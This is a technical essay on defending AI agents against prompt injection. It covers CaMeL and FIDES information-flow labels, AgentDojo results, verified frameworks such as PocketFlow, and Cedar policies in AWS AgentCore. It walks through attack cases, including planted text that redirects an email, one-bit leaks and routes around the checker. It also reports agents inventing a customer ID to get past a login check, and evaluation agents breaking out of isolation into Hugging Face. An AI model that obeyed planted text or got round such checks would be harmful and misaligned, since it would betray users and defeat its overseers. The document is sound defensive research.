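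As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, CaMeL's privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```
notes = get_last_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
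document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but that model can't send anything, and the interpreter expects an email address from it. The privileged model wrote the program without seeing the notes, so the notes can't add a step to the program.

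The notes can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then run exactly as written and send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the dual LLM pattern, and CaMeL's labels are meant to fix it. The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. (CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are tags on data, unlike seL4's capabilities, which are rights to act.) A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the address counts as coming from the notes.

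Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their labels against a policy. The policy might allow email only to trusted recipients. An address taken from the notes is not trusted, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user first, unless the address matches one the user already trusts.

Bob's real address would have the same label, because it comes from the same notes. CaMeL's advantage over the detectors in the previous section is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack. However, it also interrupts harmless requests.

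The attacker could instead leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name. If Bob isn't allowed to read the substituted document, a policy can block the email. If he is allowed to read both, he receives the wrong document without any rule being broken.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels in FIDES

CaMeL's model plans the whole task in advance. The model in FIDES chooses each step after the previous one, as in an ordinary agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every message, tool result and argument two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. A value derived from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it:

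{Ann, Ben, Cem} ∩ {Ben, Cem, Dee} = {Ben, Cem}

FIDES gives the model's output the combined labels of everything in the conversation, because it doesn't track which parts influenced the output. One untrusted email would make every later action untrusted, so FIDES stores the email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or ask a quarantined model to summarise it into another variable. It can also read the variable's contents, but from then on the conversation is untrusted.

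Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection, because planted text can still make the agent send a message, but it limits what the message can reveal and to whom. Designers can also relax the trusted-action policy, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message text to come from a web search. Sending Bob's document would still require the user's approval or a trusted list of addresses, as in CaMeL.

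The designs differ more when the next step depends on what the agent reads. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if an email requests a meeting. CaMeL's program must include that condition from the start. In FIDES, the model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read only the answer. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it, though the email's sender can still control the answer. Costa and colleagues left this restricted form of answer out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

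### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment with 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and fixed code checks whether the agent achieved each one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o, using the benchmark attack that had worked best against that model. The attack succeeded 152 times against an undefended agent and never against FIDES with its policies enforced. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES without the policies, because nothing stopped the model from opening untrusted variables and continuing.

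The count of zero successful attacks partly reflects how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real designer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's own count was three successes, but Costa and colleagues counted only attacks that broke the policies. After inspecting the three, they excluded them because either the policy allowed the action or the attack altered some text without changing the agent's steps or leaking anything.

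The defence reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The undefended agent completed about 84% of the tasks and FIDES about 50%, averaged over the four environments. An ordinary agent with the policies added completed about 42%, so hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the loss. The travel environment was the exception, because its policies allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

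A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites CaMeL's original published result of 67% of AgentDojo tasks completed. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) gives the later figure of 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

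Other researchers have since measured much lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's released code was adapted to a common test set-up, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that involved no attack. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97. Of the other 48, 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user had asked, and 26 because a policy blocked it. In everyday use, a person could approve some of the blocked actions, so some of those tasks would be interrupted rather than fail.

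These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models and set-ups differed. The results also depend on whether the policies are switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that enabling them halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for efficiency. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts both designs to agents that operate a graphical interface, the overhead was 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version's overhead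 is so high because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

### What the labels guarantee

If the interpreter, the labels and the policies are correct, untrusted text can't add a tool call to a CaMeL program, and no tool call runs unless the policies allow it. This holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, although that model's summaries may then be false.

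Costa and colleagues state their confidentiality guarantee as a mathematical property called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of a particular sequence of steps on the stored data, and let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets. The property requires that

if d₁ and d₂ look the same to the attacker, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) do too.

An agent that copies a salary into a public message violates this. An agent that posts "yes" if the salary is above a limit and "no" otherwise does not, because each sequence of steps, taken alone, posts a fixed word. An attacker who sees the word still learns something about the salary. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would practically forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

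CaMeL has a similar gap. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models an agent whose program queries the quarantined model about a stranger's email and the user's private notes, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. A planted instruction can make the answer depend on the notes. Both numbers are public constants, so the policy check passes, and the stranger learns one fact about the notes. CaMeL's stricter mode, which also labels values with the conditions that led to them, is meant to close this gap. Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

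Garby and colleagues describe two subtler leaks in CaMeL. When a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL relabels a variable only if the program takes the branch that changes it. If the program skips that branch, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still labelled public. The other leak is in the code around the interpreter, which retries after a failure. The labels don't cover this code. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

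An attacker who controls only an email can't write the program, so these leaks depend on the user's request producing a program with a vulnerable structure. Dongol's example is the most worrying, because an innocent request could easily lead to a program that sends one of two fixed replies.

Timing, error messages and the number of times a loop runs can also leak information. Tallam and Miller propose limiting loops that depend on secrets, combining repeated calls into one, treating errors as ordinary results and making sensitive operations take constant time. These techniques are established, but Tallam and Miller do not report testing them against attacks on CaMeL.

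The answer shown to the user can leak data too, as in EchoLeak. By default, FIDES treats answers as harmless and checks only tool calls. It can apply its policies to answers as well, but the designer has to know that displaying an answer can send data out.

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's message as trusted. If a user pastes in a paragraph from a hostile website, the privileged model processes it as part of the request. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the message for suspicious phrases and links, but this would reintroduce the kind of detector that adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten.

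### Has anyone verified the interpreter?

All of this depends on the interpreter applying the labels correctly, and CaMeL's interpreter has no machine-checked proof. Garby and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The proofs published in 2026 cover either models of CaMeL, the programs it runs, or a different interpreter.

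Dongol's proofs cover a mathematical model of an agent with CaMeL-style labels. They compare the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same program but never obeys planted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use an injection to tell apart any two secrets that the imaginary agent would have kept indistinguishable. For example, if the user has told the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new, but one that obtains a password reset code reveals something the imaginary agent would have kept secret.

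By this standard, Dongol proved a simple version of CaMeL secure whatever the quarantined model does. In that version, the agent drafts a reply using private notes, so the policy blocks every reply, including honest ones. The agent still leaks if the attacker can see the blocked requests, for instance in an error message. Another theorem supports a simplified form of FIDES's trusted-action policy. It shows that injections cause no additional leaks if the agent, when it first reads untrusted text, permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection causes only one call and that the attacker can't see the timing of messages.

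The proofs are about 31,600 lines long. Dongol produced them with help from Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them all. They cover only leaks, not an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

Nikolaou and colleagues instead check each CaMeL program before it runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a finite diagram of possible steps, and a model checker examines every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample and the privileged model tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can enforce rules about a whole task, such as "confirm which computer is affected before isolating it from the network". In a test, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. However, Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen most of the test's rules because CaMeL can't naturally express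 them.

CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's runtime checks, because some facts, such as who can read a shared file when the program runs, aren't known in advance. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on where data comes from. Its handling of loops is also conservative, so it may reject a safe program.

Garby and colleagues built and verified a different interpreter. Their small language, LLMbda, has commands for querying a model, starting a separate conversation and clearing one, so a programmer can build the dual LLM pattern or some other form of isolation. They wrote the interpreter in Lean, a language with machine-checked proofs, and the code they verified is the code that calls the model. The main theorem is, roughly, that changing the secrets doesn't change the probabilities of the public results, though whether a run finishes may still reveal something. It holds for every program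 in the language, including those a model writes during a run.

An agent built in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because it can't rule out those that stay within what the labels and policies allow. It also assumes the labels on incoming data are correct, so even a perfectly verified interpreter would send a document to the wrong person if someone had mistakenly labelled it public.

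### Who writes the policies?

An Android developer can list an app's permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but an agent's task changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the project. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have different permissions, and the conversation may already contain untrusted text.

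CaMeLoT can draft rules from the user's request. A language model generates requirements in a few fixed forms, such as "do A before B". Ordinary code then rejects malformed ones and translates the rest into logic. The user doesn't have to write formulas, but the model can still generate a rule that doesn't match the request.

Someone also has to label the data. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although others may have received it since. They say a designer might mark a document as trusted after a classifier checks it for injections, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee.

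When a policy blocks an action, the simplest remedy is to ask the user to approve it. Willison worries that people who see too many of these requests will approve them all. Even careful people make mistakes, and he gives the example of the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If the user approves sending Bob's document to the attacker's address, the attacker gets the document even though the interpreter worked correctly.

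Tallam and Miller propose asking the user less often, by letting the agent read open data freely, requesting a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and requiring strong authentication for irreversible or external actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the agent instead considers the policies while planning and looks for a plan that needs less human help.

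### Extending CaMeL to screens and teams of agents

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents that exchange messages, because an injection can otherwise spread from one agent to the next.

Agents that operate a graphical interface are harder to protect. CaMeL and FIDES rely on rules written for tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". A rule about mouse clicks is much less useful, because the same click can close a window or confirm a payment. The agent also depends on a quarantined model to report what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, advertisements disguised as cookie notices got past some of the checks on these reports. An attack that altered pixels got past all of them, including a check that used two models to examine both the screenshot and the page's underlying structure.

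## PocketFlow and Cedar: proofs about the software around an agent

CaMeL and FIDES use ordinary code to refuse dangerous actions, but a bug in that code could let one through. Programmers can rule out such bugs by proving that the code handles every possible request safely, much as they could for Copilot's image filter. If the model can act only through those requests, an attacker who takes over the model still can't cause a forbidden action.

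*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this approach to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. Moon and Varshney say this is, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They compare the approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control fails, so safety doesn't depend on the controller working.

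### A model that may return anything

An agent framework is software that sends text to a language model, interprets the reply as a request and carries it out. In PocketFlow, a developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node is a step, such as reading a file, and labelled arrows lead to the possible next steps. PocketFlow runs a node, follows the arrow whose label matches the action the node produces, and repeats.

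The proof needs something to stand for the language model. In Dafny, a programmer can declare a method without writing its body:

```
method {:extern} AskModel(state: State) returns (action: Action)
```

Dafny has no code to examine here, so it must allow for every value of the type `Action`, which has four kinds of action in PocketFlow. The rest of the program must be safe whichever kind comes back and whatever file name or tool name it contains. The proof therefore covers a model that serves the user, one that follows planted text, and one that searches for gaps in the rules.

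Moon and Varshney proved that a PocketFlow agent can read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

### The two-level proof

The proof uses two models of the framework, an abstract model, M, of how a safe system behaves and a concrete model, I, of how PocketFlow's loop operates. In each step of either one, the language model chooses an action a in state s, the framework emits an event e, such as reading a file, and the state becomes s′. If the framework refuses the action, the event has no outside effect. A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy, with a version Π_M for M and a version Π_I for I.

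The soundness theorem has two premises:

1. Every step of M satisfies Π_M, whatever actions the language model chooses.
2. I refines M. The two start in matching states. Whenever I takes a step from a matching state, M can take a step with the same action that emits a matching event and ends in a matching state. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

The conclusion is that for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …

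Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i.

The argument goes one step at a time. The starting states match. If the states match before step i, the second premise guarantees that M has a corresponding step with the same action. M's step is safe by the first premise, so I's step is safe too, and the states match again afterwards. The argument does not depend on how the language model chose its actions.

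If the model requests a tool that isn't on the approved list, the only possible response in M is a refusal. If the tool could still run in I, that event would match nothing M can do, and Dafny would reject the proof of the second premise.

A further set of checks connects I to an executable Dafny program, which Dafny's compiler translates into Python.

### What remains trusted

The language model, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted computing base. The base still includes the policy Π_I, the definitions of which states and events match, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's raw text into a value of type `Action`. It also includes the assumption that everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the verified loop. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and it amounts to complete mediation.

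The theorem applies to the concrete model, not the running Python, and leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. In Moon and Varshney's tests, the compiled program recorded only permitted events when given sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions.

Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, software that restricts what a program can reach. Sandboxes can fail too. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that gives an attacker higher privileges, had existed for nearly a decade when it was disclosed in April 2026. Moon and Varshney rank sandboxing below their own method because the common products lack machine-checked proofs, but they overlook seL4, a kernel that has such proofs. The two methods also do different jobs. A kernel can block an agent's network access entirely, while a verified framework can allow one request and refuse another based on its contents.

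### A valid proof that checked nothing

Writing specifications and proofs by hand is slow, so Moon and Varshney had Claude models write them and Dafny check them. They withheld the framework's code from the model while it derived the safety property, because a model that can read the code might write a specification that only restates what the code does, which would prove nothing useful. Three automatic checks then confirmed that the specification was well formed, that the proof failed when most of its content was missing, and that it failed when it contained a deliberate error.

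They tried this on two agents, once with the code withheld and once with it available, for four runs in total. Every part passed the three checks, and Dafny verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

The first agent read files and fitted the policy template well. The second answered questions by searching documents, and was supposed to open only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. When the model couldn't see the code, it reused the field for tool calls, so the proved rule became "every document opened is on the approved list". When it could see the code, it recognised that the agent's documents were not tool calls and left that field empty. The rule then became

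t ∈ approved, for every t in the empty set

which is always true. Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, although nothing constrained which documents the agent opened.

Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that each rule applies to something in at least one state the agent can reach. The failure is informative because it happened without an attacker, in a small system, to people who were trying to prevent empty specifications. The successes are limited evidence that the method would work on larger frameworks, because Moon and Varshney have not yet applied it to one with dozens of kinds of action, and each additional kind adds cases to prove.

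Other tools check how developers use a framework, not the framework itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, which checks the workflow graphs of agents built with four popular frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy about human checkpoints. AgentProof takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it can't check plans that an agent makes while running.

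### What Amazon proved about Cedar

PocketFlow is a research demonstration, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a related idea commercially in Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what. AWS lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's adopters.

Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request r only if at least one permitting rule matches it and no forbidding rule does:

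allow(r) ⇔ some permit matches r, and no forbid matches r

If no rule matches a request, Cedar denies it. Cedar has no loops and can't change stored data, so evaluating a rule always finishes and has no side effects.

*Cedar* (2024) defines the language mathematically and reports Lean proofs of several of its properties. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* explains two of them. The first is that Cedar denies any request that matches a forbidding rule, whatever the other rules are. The second is about the validator, which checks rules when someone writes them. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it will never cause a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. That proof took 18 person-days and 4,686 lines.

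These theorems describe a model of Cedar written in 1,673 lines of Lean. Customers run a separate program of about 25,000 lines of Rust, including many test cases. AWS tests whether the two agree by running both on millions of random inputs every night and comparing the answers. Cedar's developers found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, and random testing found 21 more in Cedar's components.

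Random testing links Cedar's model to its Rust program less strongly than seL4's proof, which covers the C code itself. Testing can miss a rare disagreement between the model and the program, although Cedar's small size and predictable behaviour make one less likely.

### Cedar between an agent and its tools

AWS uses Cedar in the Policy feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS released Policy as a preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

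The agent sends its tool calls to a gateway, which uses Cedar to check each one before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* treats the language model as an untrusted actor, so a gateway with a set of rules attached blocks every call unless a rule permits it. The gateway also omits tools from the agent's list if the rules would always refuse them.

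Cedar's simplicity allows a second kind of proof, about a customer's own rules. The Cedar Analysis tool translates these rules into formulas and looks for mistakes. It can detect, for example, that a rule requiring a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier never permits anything. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a rule refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone adds a condition so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis shows that the new version permits more than the old one, such as a discount on an order of 73 items, even though adding a condition seems to make the rule stricter.

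The analysis can't check whether a consistent rule is the one its author wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds should be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule below tests whether the amount is less than 500, so Cedar would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This slip is harmless, but a rule that mistakenly allowed larger refunds would be just as consistent.

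### A payment agent that can still pay wrongly

Suppose a company has an agent that reads invoices and pays them. The company wants it to pay only listed suppliers, and no more than £500 each time. A simplified Cedar rule might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
  ["Ashdown Paper", "Birch Cleaning"].contains(context.input.supplier)
  && context.input.amount <= 500
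};
```

Suppose too that a proof like the one for PocketFlow covers the software that enforces the rule. If S is the set of listed suppliers, the theorem states that whatever the model requests,

the software emits pay(p, x) only if p ∈ S and x ≤ 500.

No text in an invoice can break this rule, however persuasive it is and however thoroughly it takes over the model. But the agent can still do harm within it:

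| What the agent does | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Tries to pay £400 to an unlisted company | Yes |
| Tries to pay £5,000 to Birch Cleaning | Yes |
| Pays Birch Cleaning £480 for work that nobody did | No |
| Pays a genuine invoice for £480 twice | No |
| Ignores a genuine invoice | No |

In the third case, an attacker needs only a false invoice. It doesn't have to contain planted instructions, and even a model that resists prompt injection perfectly might treat it as genuine. The theorem and its assumptions remain true, so the old attack surface stays closed, but this is a new one by the test set out earlier.

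The rule still makes fraud much harder, because the attacker has to be a listed supplier or find some other way to profit from a payment to one. That protection depends on who controls the list and the suppliers' bank details. If the agent can edit either, planted text can get it to enter the attacker's details and then request a payment that satisfies the rule, much as Amp added commands to its own approved list.

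A more detailed specification can prevent some of the remaining harm. The company could require each payment to match an order and a delivery record that the agent can't edit, and allow only one payment per order. The third case would then require a false delivery record as well as a false invoice, and the fourth would be impossible. Source labels like CaMeL's would help less, because all invoices, honest or false, come from outside.

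In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that an agent write out its plan and run it only after the plan is proved safe. He gives an example of how easily a specification can omit something obvious. A user asks for two text files to be deleted, and the specification requires that neither file exist afterwards, so a plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Here the condition is that deleting files that match a pattern leaves all other files alone, and he reports that the plan to delete every text file then fails verification.

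### Limits on totals

The £500 limit applies to each payment separately, so twenty false invoices for £480 each would cost the company £9,600 without breaking the rule. A limit on the total requires a record of earlier payments, but standard Cedar rules use only information from the current request, as AWS explains.

AWS has since added Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar to sequences of calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total within a budget. InfoQ (2026) explains that the software works out the relevant facts from the session history and passes them to Cedar, which makes the decision. The Lean theorems about Cedar's decisions therefore don't establish that those facts are correct.

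InfoQ also describes an easy mistake in writing rules. Three requests to transfer $2,000 arrive at the same time, before any transfer has completed. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three, even if together they exceed the limit. The rule should add up requests instead. Moon and Varshney's proof leaves out concurrency, so it would not detect this kind of problem either.

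An agent can also satisfy a rule about its past actions without achieving the rule's purpose. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. This ensures that the lookup comes before the transfer, but not that the account is the right one, unless the lookup tool itself blocks access to other people's accounts.

Splitting a large transfer into smaller ones is a standard test for such systems. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that requires the agent to state each action as a logical formula, which an automatic solver compares with fixed safety rules. In repeated trials with multi-step transfers, no attack succeeded and the checker blocked no legitimate action. The central calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The trials covered a few scenarios that Wu and colleagues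 designed themselves, but they show that such a checker need not be too slow to use.

### Effects that bypass the check

These designs all assume complete mediation, meaning that every action the agent takes goes through the checker. Wu and colleagues treat the model as an adversary that knows all the rules but assume that it can't bypass the checker. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) calls being able to intercept every tool call his "sole structural assumption" about the software that runs the agent. AWS says that its rules apply to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". If an agent's program can also open its own network connection, requests sent that way never reach Cedar.

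Sometimes an effect does pass through the interface, but in a form that the rules can't usefully check. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the agent can do almost anything on the computer, even if the framework proves that it uses only permitted actions. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their guarantee is then only as good as the rules about that action. Cline's triage agent was allowed to run shell commands.

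Designers can also overlook an effect because it doesn't look like an action. A verified framework that treated answers to the user as harmless text would have allowed EchoLeak, in which the data left through Copilot's answer rather than a tool call. The cache shared by Cline's triage and release jobs is another example.

AI agents can cause harm outside the boundary their developers intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

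Unlike the false invoice, an attack of this kind makes an assumption of the proof false, so it can allow what the proof had ruled out, including payments to companies that aren't on the list. The natural remedy is to isolate the agent. If it runs in a component connected only to the checker, and only the checker holds the passwords for the payment system, the agent can pay only through the checker. On seL4, a proof could cover much of that separation, provided the system's configuration matches the design.

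The check also has to be switched on. AgentCore lets customers try out a rule in a log-only mode, which, according to AWS, records the result without affecting the decision. This is sensible for testing, but a company that forgets to activate a forbidding rule gets no protection from it.

### Detectors inside the rules

Since June 2026, the rules themselves can depend on learned components. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that customers could combine Policy with Guardrails, a set of safeguards that includes prompt injection detection, so a rule can refer to a detector's score.

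Whether this weakens the guarantee depends on how the rule uses the score. If a forbidding rule blocks payments when the score is high, and the £500 rule is unchanged, an attacker who fools the detector is still held to the £500 limit. If a permitting rule instead allows payments above £500 when the score is low, an attacker who fools the detector can make larger payments, so the detector becomes part of the trusted computing base. Cedar evaluates the rules correctly in both cases, and its theorems still hold.

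### Writing the rules and living with them

Companies often write their rules in ordinary language, and AWS lets customers describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Dantas and colleagues identify such translation as the main bottleneck in making agents safe. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1% of its translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These figures come from older models and a different formal language, so they are a poor guide to how often today's models get a Cedar rule wrong. Still, they show that checking a rule's form can miss most errors in its meaning.

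Blocking bad actions doesn't guarantee that an agent does its job. In a study by Dantas and colleagues of two fairly small models on customer-service tasks, the safeguards blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. They call this loss in task completion the verifier tax. After a refusal, the agents often tried another forbidden route, for example by inventing a customer's identification number to get past a login check.

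For the payment agent, a failed task may be better than a wrong payment, but a company whose agent hardly ever finishes its work will be tempted to loosen the rules. Enforcing rules doesn't have to reduce task completion. The Agent-C system steers the model towards a permitted action when it is about to choose a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

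All of this evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assessed, including the verifier tax, which rests on a single study. They also found no systematic attempts to attack the whole chain, from the written requirement to the software that enforces it.

Dantas and colleagues identify a gap that a better rule language alone won't fill. Of the seven systems they compared, six didn't check whether the identifiers an agent supplies are genuine, and the seventh did so only partly. AWS's bulk-discount rule, for example, takes the customer's tier from a login token that the model can't alter, but takes the product type from the model's own request. An agent could therefore get the discount on a limited-edition product by describing it as ordinary stock, unless the discount tool looks up the product itself. Dantas and colleagues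 propose comparing identifiers with a trusted record before acting on them, which none of the surveyed systems yet does.

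## Plans to verify critical software, and the cyber balance

The designs described so far each protect a single system. Several organisations want to verify critical software on a much larger scale, with AI writing most of the proofs. They hope this will favour defenders by leaving attackers fewer flaws to find. One objection is that verified software will increasingly work alongside learned components, which attackers can steer.

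### Replacing patches with proofs

Galois, a company that has worked on formal methods for more than 25 years, sets out one such plan in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. With help from AI models such as Claude Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can search for flaws the same way and need only one good bug, so Galois argues that defenders can't win by patching faster. It wants to prove that critical parts, such as memory isolation and access control, are correct, and calls this "the last patch you need". That is optimistic, because every new feature needs its own proof and may break existing proofs, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out.

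The plan is to measure how well AI can verify software, improve the tools, and then verify real systems. To measure this, Galois is building a benchmark, *Metron*, with the Kestrel Institute and Kry10, a company that works with seL4. Mathematics for Safe AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, is funding the benchmark. The test problems will stay private so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a published proof. According to its page *AI + formal methods*, Galois is also using AI to verify old VPN software and to rewrite C code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

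Galois acknowledges that AI infrastructure brings "new and poorly understood attack surfaces" and plans to apply formal guarantees to that infrastructure. Those guarantees could protect the software that runs a model, but the plan doesn't include a specification for how the model itself should behave.

### What the proofs would cost

The cyber resilience essay estimates the human effort from seL4, which it puts at 10,000 lines of code and 20 person-years. If effort grows with the square of the code's size, and AI makes the work s times faster, then verifying n lines takes about

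20 × (n / 10,000)² ÷ s person-years.

With a tenfold speed-up from AI, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. The essay assumes that a major project could devote at most 7,500 person-years to verification, an estimate of the effort that had gone into writing the Linux kernel by 2008. That would be enough to verify roughly 100,000 lines without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1 million with a hundredfold one. Linux now has about 40 million lines.

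The essay therefore recommends small, widely used programs, such as the database SQLite (156,000 lines) and libcurl (149,000), which transfers data over the internet. Neither has learned components. However, the estimate rests on a single project. The square law also favors splitting large programs, since ten separate parts of 100,000 lines would take a tenth of the effort of one program of 1 million, if engineers could prove with little effort that the parts work together.

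The cost of AI may no longer be a serious obstacle to verifying a system the size of seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts between 70,000 and 140,000 proof goals (individual statements to prove) in the seL4 project. At $12.60 each, the reported average for an existing AI prover on benchmark problems, proving them all would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. By comparison, 20 person-years of work at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $4 million. The AI estimate assumes that the prover eventually succeeds on every goal and that kernel proofs cost no more than benchmark problems. It also excludes the cost of writing the specification.

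AI has been getting better at writing such proofs, from a low base. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reported that the best model on a benchmark called Verina wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks but successful proofs for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two reasoning models recognising the context of an seL4 theorem but misusing a standard proof command. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) described giving whole theorems to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and having it write the complete proof without prescribing a method.

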